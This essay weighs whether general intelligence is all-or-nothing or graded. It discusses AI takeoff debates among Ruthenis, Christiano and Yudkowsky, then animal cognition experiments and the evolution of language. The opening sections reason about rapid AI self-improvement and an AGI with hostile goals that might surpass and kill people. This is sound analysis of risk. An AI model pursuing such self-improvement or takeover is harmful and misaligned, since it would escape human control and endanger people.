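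He could still be right that efficiency rises in a sudden step. In the comments he suggested that once a system has enough concepts and rules of thumb, some part of it starts to work as a general-purpose machine, though nobody designed it to. This is a reasonable hypothesis about how minds develop, but no theorem about Turing machines supports it, so it needs evidence from actual minds.

Another commenter found it hard to treat general intelligence as all or nothing, because he kept switching between doubting that people had it and believing that most animals and language models did.

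### A sharp line with no jump

Another reader agreed with Ruthenis that universality is binary but expected no jump. On this view, a system's rules of thumb gradually become more complex and more general, and eventually pass the threshold for universality. Similarly, a student whose mark rises from 49% to 50% goes from a fail to a pass without knowing much more. The reader thought that the language models of 2023 might already be universal, and that safety problems wouldn't change much in character at the threshold, so developers could learn from systems on both sides of it.

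Ruthenis answered that a universal system becomes self-sustaining. The reader accepted that building concepts on concepts could start a new feedback loop, but said that AI research already has several. For example, better AI helps researchers build better AI. It wasn't clear to the reader why the new loop should be much stronger than the old ones. The reader also noted that they were now discussing a sudden change in the *rate* of improvement, which could matter as much as a sudden change in ability if it was large enough.

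Ruthenis thought the new loop would be stronger because thinking is faster than doing experiments. This assumes that existing data contain the answers to many open scientific questions, so that a clever enough mind could find them without collecting more. His evidence was that AI can work out the shapes of proteins better than any method people had devised by hand. This shows that scientists had not learned everything they could from the data.

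But Ruthenis describes the protein programs as narrow AI. A system without general intelligence made a discovery that people had failed to make, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that systems below the line contribute nothing new. The programs also learned from many thousands of protein shapes that laboratories had measured over decades. Few fields have data that good, and elsewhere even a very fast thinker might have to wait for experiments.

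### Christiano's reply and Yudkowsky's response

The argument from universality was in circulation before Ruthenis wrote it up. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) expected AI to transform the world over several years, not suddenly. He called this a slow takeoff, though it would be slow only compared with a sudden one. He defined it as the world economy doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, while at 3% a year it takes more than two decades.

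Christiano thought that if universality is very useful, an AI would become universal while it was still slow, expensive and well below people in other respects. Developers try to make each system as useful as they can, so they would give up speed or pay more to get universality as soon as possible. He thought people were misled by imagining a weak AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks. In that picture, the AI becomes universal only when the handicap has disappeared, somewhere near the human level, and then improves very quickly.

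He also believed researchers could already build a universal AI, which would learn by itself and reach any level of ability given enough time. He thought they hadn't because it would be "really slow" and universality isn't important to performance. Levin's search, which runs every program side by side, is an extreme example of a system that is general but useless.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) published Yudkowsky's point-by-point comments on the essay, made in September 2021, along with a conversation between them. Yudkowsky thought it "very plausibly true" that AI would be weaker than people when it first became universal. But he objected that Christiano had shown only that AI might become universal early, and had not addressed how long it would then take to become dangerous. A company with an exciting result might give the next version a hundred times as much computing power. The first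 universal AI would also have advantages that our ancestors lacked when they began to think generally, because it could do exact arithmetic, write software and examine its own code.

Christiano had also argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might last a month, or an hour. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An almost critical pile came before the critical one, but only by an hour.

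Neutrons in a reactor multiply in the same way as ideas that lead to further ideas. Each neutron that splits an atom leads, on average, to k more that do the same. Reactions with k at 0.999 and 1.001 look much alike at first. After 100 generations, 1,000 starting neutrons have become about 905 in the first case and 1,105 in the second. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has almost certainly died out and the second has nearly 22 million neutrons.

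This tiny change has an enormous effect, but how long the effect takes depends on the length of each generation. With k at 1.001, the number of neutrons doubles about every 693 generations. If a generation takes a tenth of a second, that is a little over a minute. If each generation were a week of work on the next version of an AI system, doubling would take about thirteen years. So even if self-improvement has a critical point, its speed depends on how much each round adds and how long each round takes, and universality doesn't determine either.

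Yudkowsky couldn't see what Christiano's claim about existing universal AI had to do with the speed of takeoff. He guessed that Christiano was answering people who expect a sudden takeoff because they think universality will come late and suddenly. If so, the claim is a reasonable answer to them and to Ruthenis. But Yudkowsky's own case relies mainly on the gap between chimpanzees and people, and doesn't depend on universality arriving late.

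Yudkowsky does not treat generality as strictly all or nothing either. He described GPT-3, then a leading language model, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns games, as having "a weirdly shallow kind of generality". He thought both were less deeply general than chimpanzees, though better than chimpanzees at a wide variety of tasks. His forecast requires a very steep step in ability at some point, which is possible even if generality comes in degrees before and after that step.

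### Opposite forecasts from one premise

Ruthenis agrees with Deutsch about people, writing in a footnote that humans "possess the full general-intelligence algorithm". But he adds that the algorithm can't rewrite certain parts of the human mind, so a person can't become a flawless programmer by editing his own brain. Yudkowsky sometimes speaks of AI that would be "more general" than people, but Ruthenis thinks this disagreement is mostly about words.

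Both men also think that language models won't turn into AGI just by getting bigger or more convincing, and both expect a jump when AGI comes. But Deutsch concludes that an AGI will be a person like any other, not superior to us in kind, while Ruthenis concludes that it will probably surpass us and may kill us. One commenter asked Ruthenis why an AGI should be able to take over the world when people, who also have general intelligence, generally can't.

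Ruthenis argues that an AGI could have the same kind of intelligence as people, but much more of it. It could have far more working memory and rewrite its own habits. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with some thoughts 10,000 times as fast as a person's. If all its thinking were that fast, it would do a year's worth of human thinking in 53 minutes, even if it could never have an idea beyond us. These are differences in efficiency, which is a matter of degree. If people are already universal, generality can't explain why an AGI would overtake them, although it might explain how the AGI caught up.

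Deutsch would answer that people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. That may be true in the long run, but nobody yet knows how to make a brain run faster, whereas an AI company can move a program to a faster computer as soon as it buys one. His answer is reassuring only if people can speed up their thinking before an AGI with hostile goals could do much harm. That depends on engineering and on the AGI's goals, and people who agree about universality can still disagree about both.

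## What experiments with animals show

Deutsch, Ruthenis and Yudkowsky all rely on the wide gap between people and other animals, but both the binary and graded views can explain it. The psychologist Euan Macphail took an extreme version of the binary view. For more than twenty years he held that all vertebrates except humans are equally intelligent, and that language raised people to a different level.

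In *Crossing the Rubicon*, Corballis (2020) argues instead that the abilities behind language, such as imagining the future, evolved gradually and that other species have them in varying degrees. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, fire when the rat is at a particular spot in a maze. They also fire in sequences that trace routes the rat took earlier or might take next. Deutsch could attribute this to an inherited program like the wolf's, since rats have always had to find routes. An animal's performance across many different kinds of problem should be a better test of generality.

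### The general factor

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor, g, which typically accounts for about 40% of the variation in people's scores. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews the search for a similar factor in animals.

The best evidence comes from mice. In the standard set of five tasks, a mouse learns to fear a signal, avoid something unpleasant, get through a maze, tell smells apart and find its way in a pool of water. When one team gave these tasks to 241 mice, a single factor explained 38% of the variation in their scores. Mice with high scores were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones, and training a mouse's working memory raised its scores. But a different set of tasks, given to 60 mice,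 produced no convincing general factor.

The results for apes are mixed. One team found a general factor in 99 chimpanzees across 13 tasks, and got similar results when it retested 86 of them two years later. Another team analysed 106 chimpanzees and found two separate factors instead. But the same analysis found three separate factors in human toddlers, so its chimpanzee result is weak evidence that chimpanzees lack general intelligence.

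Across 62 primate species, a single factor explained 65% of the variation in how often observers had reported innovation, tool use, social learning, deception and the extraction of hidden food. Species with larger brains scored higher on this factor.

None of this shows that any particular mouse or monkey has general intelligence. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, replied to Burkart and colleagues that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction and not a cognitive trait. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* likewise notes that g describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member is. A hundred identical geniuses would have no general factor at all, because the factor depends on differences between individuals. A hundred mice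 with nothing but special-purpose skills could have a strong one, if the healthier mice did better at everything. (In a sample of 43 mice, general activity, physical condition, the senses and fear didn't explain the factor, so health is probably not the whole story.)

The general factor makes it less likely that each of an animal's skills is independent of the others. But a supporter of the binary view can accept that, because a better working memory would help a mouse with most tasks without adding to the range of tasks it can do.

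### Apes and toddlers on the same tests

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as copying a solution, following someone's gaze or working out what someone was trying to do. The children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% of the physical tasks right, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks the children got about 74% right, and the apes about 35%.

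Herrmann and colleagues took this as evidence that children have special skills for learning from other people, rather than more intelligence of every kind. The comparison wasn't entirely fair, because the experimenters were human, so only the apes had to interpret the behavior of another species.

The children and chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks. Children of that age can talk, and the binary view presumably counts them as having general intelligence. If so, a mind can have general intelligence and still do no better than a chimpanzee at finding a reward under a cup. Either special-purpose skills are enough for such tasks, or general intelligence takes years to improve performance on them. In both cases, a chimpanzee's good score is weak evidence about whether it has any general intelligence.

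### Monkeys and nested brackets

Other researchers have looked for a single ability that might mark the line. A popular candidate is recursion, which means putting a structure inside another of the same kind. In "The mouse the cat chased ran", one clause sits inside another, so the listener has to match the cat with the chasing before matching the mouse with the running. A machine with one stack can match pairs like this to any depth. Noam Chomsky and others have argued that among animals only humans can use recursion.

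Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020) tested this without language in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*. Four brackets appeared in random places on a touchscreen, and the subject had to touch them in the right order. Here C and c stand for opening and closing curly brackets, R and r for round ones, and S and s for square ones. All subjects learned two orders, CRrc and CSsc. Then R, r, S and s appeared together for the first time, and the researchers accepted any order. A subject who had learned the nested pattern would touch RSsr or SRrs. One who had learned only that opening brackets come before closing ones would produce crossed orders, such as RSrs, as often as nested ones.

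Two of the 24 possible orders are nested, so touching at random would produce a nested order about 8% of the time. Ten American adults produced nested orders 93% of the time. Adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people in Bolivia, did the task with printed cards and produced them 63% of the time. The rate was 43% for American children aged three to five and 26% for three rhesus monkeys. But the monkeys produced 47 nested orders and 50 crossed ones, so they had probably learned only roughly where in a list each bracket belonged.

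The monkeys then trained on two more lists, with about 1,800 attempts at each, and took another test of the same kind. Out of 200 answers, 49 were nested and 19 were crossed. Nested answers were no more common than before, but crossed answers had fallen from 28% to under 10%. Two monkeys, Beyoncé and Horatio, gave 48 of the 49 nested answers. The third, Coltrane, usually finished one pair before starting the other. In a final experiment with brackets the monkeys had never seen, only Beyoncé did clearly better than chance, with 34 nested answers and 16 crossed ones.

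The researchers also estimated how likely each subject was to be using a nested strategy. The estimate for Beyoncé, a macaque, was higher than for 76% of the children and 52% of the Tsimane' adults. Unless she was doing something simpler that looks the same, the test can't be measuring what separates children from macaques.

### Could crows nest brackets without understanding nesting?

In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) gave the same test to two carrion crows. The crows produced 80 nested orders and 38 crossed ones in 212 answers. They did about as well as the children and didn't need the two extra lists that the monkeys had.

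The psychologist Arnaud Rey thinks simple association could explain this. He objects that every closing bracket had a border around it, as Scientific American reports in *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*. Lind and Jon-And (2025) explain his argument in more detail in *Sequences and animal intelligence*. A crow learns not to start with bordered brackets, so it pecks R and then S. In training, s always came straight after S, so the crow pecks s next. Only r is left, so the crow produces the correctly nested order RSsr without any idea of nesting.

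Liao told Scientific American that if the crows had learned only to put the closing brackets last, they would have produced as many crossed orders as nested ones. That is true, but it doesn't address the part of Rey's argument about which bracket directly followed which.

Her team's experiment with three pairs of brackets is a better answer. Six brackets can appear in 720 orders, of which six are nested, so a random order would be nested less than 1% of the time. The crows nested the brackets 43% of the time, although more than half of their answers fitted none of the patterns the researchers were looking for. If a crow has trained on ABCcba, it knows that c comes straight after C, but b never came straight after B, nor a straight after A. So if a test contains no innermost pair, the crow can't use association to work out which closing bracket to peck first.

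In some tests, each bracket could also keep the position it had held in training, and the crows nested the brackets 65% of the time. In others, two pairs competed for the same position, so remembering positions wasn't enough, and the crows nested them 31% of the time, still far above chance. But eight of the twelve harder lists contained an innermost pair. The 31% covers all twelve, so we can't tell from it how well the crows did when neither positions nor neighbours could help them.

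A more demanding test uses patterns nested more deeply than those in training. A machine with a finite number of states and no stack can match brackets up to three deep, but the same machine may fail at a fourth level. In *Discovery of a Recursive Principle*, people practised on one, two and three levels of a nested pattern, and about 40% of them got the first four-level example right. Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025), in *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, also found that adults could handle sequences longer than those they had trained on. Liao and colleagues didn't try this with their crows, partly because even children struggle with it. An animal's failure wouldn't prove much anyway if most people also fail the test at first.

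Nested patterns in animals' natural behaviour are harder still to interpret. *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans* reports patterns within patterns in the apes' calls, but it also lists Romanesco broccoli as an example of recursion in nature, so a nested pattern alone does not show that an animal thinks recursively.

### Relations between relations

The argument about the crows repeats an older one. In "Darwin's mistake", a 2008 article, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that human and animal minds differ in kind. They accepted that animals learn relations they can perceive, such as one thing being bigger than another, but held that only people reason about relations between relations. A student does this when she sees that a current in a wire is like water in a pipe. The wire and the pipe look nothing alike, so she has to compare how the parts of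 each are related.

In a common test of this ability, an animal sees two identical shapes, such as two circles, and must choose between two squares and a triangle with a star. The two squares are the right answer because they also match. Pigeons and baboons had passed such tests with 16 icons in each display. Penn and his co-authors replied that the animals could have been judging how much variety each display contained. Sixteen different icons have 4 bits of variety and sixteen identical ones have none, so the difference is easy to spot. With only two icons, the difference shrinks to 1 bit, and the animals did worse.

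In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues gave the two-icon version to two hooded crows. They had trained the crows only to match cards that shared a colour, a shape or a number of items, but the crows still chose the right card most of the time. This is strong evidence against the claim that no animal can match relations, though picking a card is very different from using an analogy to explain something. Penn and his co-authors had described people as coming much closer than other animals to a system that handles symbols by rules, which allows that other animals might come part of the way.

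### More memory, or a different kind

Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi, who both worked on the monkey experiment, argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024) that people are more intelligent than other animals because they can process more information and share more of it between memory, attention and learning. They think a difference of degree in this capacity can lead to differences of kind in what a mind can do. For example, a mind that can hold only four things at once can't use a rule that relates five, however long it practises.

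The bracket experiment gives them some support. Children who could repeat longer strings of digits nested more often, while age made almost no difference. The monkeys also made more slips than any of the human groups. The researchers estimated that without slips the monkeys would have nested 38% of the time instead of 26%, and the gap with the children would have shrunk from 17 percentage points to 10. But the monkeys did better than the children on the training lists (68% right against 60%), and at first they still showed no preference for nesting. They had also practised each list at least 800 times. The monkeys could remember the lists well enough, but they learned less from them than the children did.

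If the capacity account is right, Deutsch is probably wrong to think that apes have enough memory for a human mind and lack only the program.

Lind and Jon-And suspect that animals have a different kind of memory for sequences from humans. In their model, everything an animal perceives leaves a trace that fades within seconds or minutes. An animal that sees a green light and then a red one has a weak trace of green and a strong trace of red, but no exact record of the order. They apply this model to an experiment in which zebra finches learned to respond to the sounds ABA and BAB, but not to AAB, ABB, BAA or BBA. A finch that had learned the rule "the first and last sounds are the same" should respond to ABBA. The finches mostly didn't, as the model predicts, because ABBA ends in BBA, which they had learned not to respond to. Human infants do much better with such patterns. *Budgerigars show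 limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task* describes an earlier experiment in which seven-month-olds picked up such a pattern from spoken syllables and recognised it in new ones.

A dispute in 2025 shows how hard it is to tell a missing ability from a very inefficient one. Reindl and colleagues dropped two items, one after the other, into a tube. Each item was either a ball of paper or a treat, and the animal had to choose the tube only if paper went in first and a treat second. None of the 23 squirrel monkeys and 24 capuchins completed the training. Of 13 chimpanzees, three completed all 300 test trials without reaching the pass mark, and one of those three reached it after 324 trials. People learned much faster, though their procedure was slightly different.

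Reindl and colleagues concluded that people may not have a uniquely good memory for sequences. In *Results from Reindl et al. (2025) support rather than challenge the sequence*, Lind, Wartel and colleagues (2025) took the same results as evidence that they do. If the chimpanzee's success wasn't due to luck or a simpler trick, then a chimpanzee can do the task, but far less efficiently than people can. That difference in efficiency might matter more in practice than a sharp line between what the two species can and can't do.

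### The cat and the door handle

Deutsch told Patel that a cat could, without any creativity, open a door by jumping on the handle, using the same inherited program that gets it onto a branch. He also made two testable claims about such programs.

Deutsch said that dogs have no concept of making matters temporarily worse, and that a dog caught in a bush can only shake itself until it gets out. But researchers often give animals detour problems, in which the animal has to move away from a reward to get round a barrier. Burkart and colleagues describe a study of 68 border collies in which four of the six tasks were detours, and the researchers measured how quickly the dogs completed them. So dogs can at least move away from something in order to reach it. Deutsch has a possible answer, because he also said that an animal could easily have a program for doing this if its ancestors had often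 needed it.

His other claim was that the same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same circumstances. Digger wasps behave much like this. If someone interrupts a wasp while it is measuring a hole for its larva, it restarts the routine. Chimpanzees vary more. Those from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities don't.

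Learning can produce such differences without creativity, so it gives Deutsch a better explanation than inherited programs alone. Gulls, for example, have to learn to look for bags of crisps. Lind and Jon-And explain that once a bag has led to food, the sight of a bag becomes rewarding in itself, so the gull learns to do whatever leads to a bag, and then whatever leads to that. Patel's cat may have learned to open the door in similar stages, even if it never saw another cat do it.

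So Deutsch would have to say that the next wolf does the same thing if it has the same genes *and* the same experience. But that might be equally true of people. He believes human creativity is a program too, and an exact copy of a person in the same situation would presumably have the same idea, apart from chance. We therefore can't tell a creative program from an uncreative one by how predictable it is. The difference must be in the range of problems the program can handle.

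Researchers could test that range with problems that neither evolution nor training has prepared an animal for. Lind and Jon-And point out that an animal with ten possible actions needs about 1,000 attempts to find a particular sequence of three by blind trial. A sequence of six would take about a million. A researcher could build a set of boxes that each open only after a different sequence of six actions, with no reward along the way, and let the animal see how each mechanism works. An animal that opened most of the boxes within a few dozen attempts would be working something out, because blind trial would be far too slow and no single inherited habit would open them all. A simpler test for the cat would be a door whose handle has to go up, since a cat following a program for jumping onto branches would keep jumping on the handle.

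Young wild chimpanzees take nearly four years to learn to combine the five actions for cracking a nut with a stone, even though they grow up among adults who do it. There is therefore little reason to expect animals to succeed quickly in experiments.

If an animal opened the boxes, a defender of the binary view could still credit a more sophisticated special-purpose program, just as a defender of the graded view can blame any failure on poor memory or boredom. The graded view predicts partial success like that of Beyoncé and the crows, but special-purpose skills could also explain it. That explanation gets weaker as the range of problems gets wider, because a program that could open any box a researcher might build would no longer be special-purpose. The crows did not show anything near that range. They spent weeks learning lists of three pairs, then produced nested orders of the same length.

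## Whether human generality evolved in one step

Crows and chimpanzees handle a far narrower range of problems than people do, yet a chimpanzee's brain looks much like ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw on this comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that humans and chimpanzees both have a visual cortex, an amygdala and a hippocampus, and that people have no extra "engineering" module that explains how they got to the Moon. Our wiring is a little different and our prefrontal cortex is more developed, but the main visible difference is that our brains are three or four times larger.

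Yudkowsky and Soares infer that intelligence has at least one threshold, where a small change has a very large effect. But they don't argue that generality is all or nothing. In their account, our ancestors' brains got slightly bigger and better at each step, as a reactor approaches its critical point one piece of uranium at a time. They admit that nobody knows what the threshold was. It might have been communication, abstract thought, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough before they were much use together.

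A mixture like this can produce a steep rise without any new ingredient. Suppose building a boat takes ten abilities. If each works half the time, all ten will work together in about one attempt in a thousand. If each works nine times in ten, all ten will work together in about a third of attempts.

The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out every species in between. Humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor about six to eight million years ago, and all the other species on our side of the split (the hominins) are extinct. According to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026), up to fifteen of them overlapped in time with the first widespread type of stone tool. If they were alive today, we might see a gradual change from ape to human or a sudden jump between two neighbouring species, and the gap between humans and chimpanzees is compatible with either.

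People with brains as large as ours lived for well over 100,000 years without metal, wheels or writing. Reaching the Moon took accumulated knowledge as well as a human brain, so a comparison between a chimpanzee and an astronaut reflects differences in both.

### The growth of the brain

The earliest hominins had brains of about 350 millilitres, and people late in the Old Stone Age averaged 1,499, according to *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*. This increase took about seven million years. At 25 years to a generation, brains grew by an average of about 4 millilitres every thousand generations.

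An average can hide jumps, so *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) used 285 fossil skulls to separate the growth within each species from the differences between species. The analysis allowed for body size, uncertain dates and a thousand possible family trees. Brains grew gradually within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones, with no sign of bursts when new species formed. Growth might well speed up like this if bigger brains led to better tools or richer social lives, which then favoured still bigger brains. But *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* disputes that the growth was gradual, and describes long periods in which brains hardly grew.

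Brain size is a poor guide to ability. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, was about a metre tall and had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a great ape's. Yet *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits the species with sophisticated tools. The way a brain works may therefore matter more than its size. Deutsch thinks apes lack the right program, and a program could change abruptly in a slowly growing brain without leaving a trace in the skull.

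### An operation that can't be half present

The clearest academic argument for a single step concerns language. Noam Chomsky and the computer scientist Robert Berwick hold that human language depends on one basic operation, called Merge, which takes two items and puts them into a set. Merge can then apply to its own output. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, use it to build "ate the apples", and we can extend their example to a whole sentence:

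1. Merge "the" and "apples" to get {the, apples}.
2. Merge "ate" with the result to get {ate, {the, apples}}.
3. Merge "the" and "children" to get {the, children}.
4. Merge the two phrases to get {{the, children}, {ate, {the, apples}}}.

Three more rounds, adding "that", "said" and "Mary", extend the sentence to "Mary said that the children ate the apples", and further rounds could add that somebody else doubts Mary said it.

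Merge can also join a structure with a part of itself. To get the last three words of "Guess what boys eat", it first builds {boys, {eat, what}}, just as it would build {boys, {eat, apples}}. It then joins this set with the "what" inside it, which gives {what, {boys, {eat, what}}}. The speaker pronounces only the first "what", but the listener understands it in both places, as a question and as the thing eaten. Linguists call this internal Merge and the ordinary kind external Merge.

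Berwick and Chomsky suggest that a single mutation slightly rewired one person's brain and produced Merge, an operation that can combine words to unlimited depth. Supporters of this theory usually date the mutation to about 80,000 years ago. Berwick and Chomsky argue that Merge couldn't have evolved gradually, because a creature that could combine words only three deep wouldn't have half of an unlimited operation. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they write that "there can be no series of small steps that leads to infinite yield". Richard Dawkins likewise calls recursion "an all or nothing software trick".

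*Infinite Generation of Language Unreachable From a Stepwise Approach* (Huybregts, 2019) gives the best defence of this reasoning. Its example is a language in which every sentence is a row of a's. Two rules can generate all the sentences, because a sentence is either an "a" or an "a" followed by another sentence. But if sentences can have no more than five a's, a grammar of this type needs nine rules, and even a list of the sentences needs five. The unlimited grammar is simpler, so Huybregts concludes that a limited grammar can't have been an earlier stage.

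But complicated, limited systems often come before simple, unlimited ones, as picture writing came before the alphabet. A limit also needs no extra rules if it comes from a lack of memory. A creature with Huybregts's two rules, but enough memory for only five a's, would never get past five. *On recursion* makes a similar point about a machine that calculates π, whose rules determine every digit even if its tape has room for only two.

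An ancestor with a short memory could have had all of Merge but made very little use of it. Its descendants could then have used Merge more as their memories improved. There would be a sharp line between ancestors without Merge and those with it, but nobody watching at the time would have noticed it.

### Simple to describe, hard to build

The linguists Pedro Tiago Martins and Cedric Boeckx think it is a fallacy to infer that Merge came from a single mutation because it is an indivisible operation. Their argument in *Language evolution and complexity considerations* (2019) relies on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Merge is a description of what the brain computes. The description is simple, but the circuits and genes behind the computation may be complicated and have a long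 history. Martins and Boeckx know of no new behaviour in any species that came from a single mutation.

They also ask whether the same logic would mean that counting and walking upright each came from a single mutation, since half-counting and half-bipedalism are hard to imagine. Yet both exist, as many small children can fetch one or two toys on request for months before they can fetch six, and several early hominins walked upright but kept features suited to climbing.

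Martins and Boeckx then suggest that Merge could have evolved in two steps. In "the cat the dog chased escaped", the links between nouns and verbs are nested, like the brackets in the tests on monkeys and crows. In a Swiss German sentence that translates word for word as "we Hans the house helped paint", "Hans" belongs with "helped" and "the house" with "paint", so the links cross. One stack is enough for nesting, but crossed links require more memory. Our ancestors could have gained nesting first, through external Merge, and crossing thousands of years later, through internal Merge.

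Berwick and Chomsky (2019) replied in the same journal with *All or nothing*. They agree that an operation with a simple description can have a complicated history, and say they never denied it, but they reject the proposal that Merge evolved in two steps. They argue that external Merge is Merge restricted to two separate items, while internal Merge requires one item to be part of the other. Each is therefore more complex than Merge itself, and a species that had both would still need a further step to reach the unrestricted operation. They add that stack machines process symbols in a fixed order, whereas the sets that Merge builds have no order, and that even "where are you going" involves internal Merge, although its links are nested.

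Berwick and Chomsky are right that the two-step story's pairing of each type of Merge with a type of machine doesn't work within Chomsky's theory. But Martins and Boeckx offered the story only as an illustration. Their main point is that a simple description doesn't imply a simple history, and Berwick and Chomsky accept it. If that point is right, the fact that nobody can have half of Merge is no evidence that Merge arose all at once. Berwick and Chomsky also repeat the fallacy when they object to the two steps, because they assume that evolution would have reached the operation with the shortest description first.

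Their remaining argument is that an unlimited operation differs in kind from any limited one. That may be true of Merge however long it took to evolve. A writing system either can or can't spell every word in a language, but scribes could build one that can by adding signs for sounds a few at a time, and each sign was useful before the set was complete. Similarly, a mental ability could have evolved gradually even if its description can't be divided into parts.

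Supporters of a gradual origin still have to say what the useful early stages were. Progovac (2019), in *Minimalism in the Light of Biology*, proposes a simple early grammar of very short clauses, in which words don't move and clauses don't contain other clauses. Corballis describes a scale that runs from no combining, to joining two words, to adding a word to a phrase, to joining one phrase with another. He accepts that no other animal is known to reach the top level.

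Japanese tits, small woodland birds, may have reached the level of joining two signals. Palazzolo (2025), in *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax*, describes how they use one call to warn of danger and another to summon their companions. When they hear the warning followed by the summons, they approach while looking out for danger. They do the same when researchers replace the summons with another species' version, so they apparently understand the two calls separately. But nobody has found them making new combinations, such as a food call followed by a summons.

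### The odds against one large mutation

Berwick and Chomsky also argued that there wasn't enough time for several mutations to spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* (de Boer, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) tests this with a model that multiplies the chance that a mutation occurs by the chance that it then spreads to the whole population.

According to their formulas, a mutation that doubled the number of children people raised would have about a 49% chance of spreading to everyone, while one that increased the number by a tenth would have only a 9% chance. But the smaller mutation would be about 500 billion times as likely to occur. On the same figures, about sixteen successful mutations of average size would add up to a doubling, and several of them could spread at the same time.

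That ratio depends on a number the researchers had to estimate from a small set of virus experiments. If beneficial mutations typically had effects three times as large in people, the ratio would fall to about 8,000. The model also assumes that the mutation for Merge was very beneficial from the start. Chomsky thinks Merge first helped with private thought, but someone who had Merge and very few concepts to combine might have gained only a little. Single mutations with small benefits are common in this model. So the result makes it unlikely that one mutation transformed people's lives immediately, but one mutation could still have completed a mechanism that became valuable much later.

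### Three million years of tools

Archaeologists have found many smaller changes in the record, rather than the one great change they might expect if general intelligence had arrived in one step and quickly changed what people could do. The last two rows of this table come from Bolhuis and colleagues, and the rest come from Key.

| Years ago | Early evidence |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Large, sharp stone flakes that someone struck on purpose, in Kenya |
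| 2.9 million | Oldowan tools, which are flakes struck from a stone held in the hand |
| 1.76 million | Acheulean tools, such as hand-axes with both faces shaped |
| 1.5 million | Systematic making of bone tools |
| 780,000 | Definite use of fire |
| At least 400,000 | Wooden spears, digging sticks and structures |
| 320,000 to 280,000 | Levallois flakes, which the toolmaker plans by shaping the stone first |
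| 100,000 | Shell beads |
| 80,000 | Geometric engravings, in South Africa |

Researchers disagree about which changes mattered most. *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us* identifies two turning points, about 3.4 million and 1.9 million years ago. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, found that tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago. They concluded that toolmakers then began to build on earlier generations' improvements, which let them make things no one person would have invented alone.

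Toolmaking skill also comes in degrees. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four nested levels of action in striking an Oldowan flake and six in striking a late Acheulean one. The later toolmaker had to prepare the edge of the stone before striking it, and that preparation had its own steps.

A change 600,000 years ago came long before our species, and ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that it may even have come before our ancestors split from the Neanderthals'. This is a problem for the view that Merge made the difference 80,000 years ago. Bolhuis and colleagues reply that people can learn toolmaking by imitation, so stone tools aren't evidence of language. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that late Acheulean methods were extremely hard to learn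 just by watching, especially fixing a stone to a handle with adhesive. Key thinks even the first hand-axes may have required language.

Proposed dates for language therefore range from about 1.8 million to 80,000 years ago. If there was a single step, it left too little evidence for researchers to date it to within a factor of twenty.

Genetics gives a better idea of the latest possible date for the origin of the capacity for language. All living peoples have language, and *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population* argues that their ancestors had begun to split into separate populations by about 135,000 years ago. The capacity probably existed before the split, unless later interbreeding spread it.

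### The long wait for farming and writing

Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco suggest that our species is about 300,000 years old. Farming began less than 12,000 years ago, and modern science is about 400 years old. A late mutation is unlikely to explain farming, because people in several parts of the world took it up independently, long after their ancestors had separated. The milder and steadier climate after the last ice age probably helped farming begin.

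People also had some of what they needed for writing long before they wrote. Between about 43,000 and 34,000 years ago, people living in caves in southwestern Germany carved rows of notches, dots and crosses on tools, flutes and ivory figurines. One typical row has two crosses, then eight notches, then four more notches. In *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, Bentz and Dutkiewicz (2026) measured how varied the signs in each row were and how often a sign repeated on 260 of these objects.

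They compared the carved rows with modern writing and with clay tablets from Mesopotamia, where scribes later developed cuneiform. Their computer programs easily distinguished the rows from modern writing, which rarely has the same sign twice in a row, but couldn't reliably distinguish the rows from the earliest tablets, which date from about 3500 to 3350 BC.

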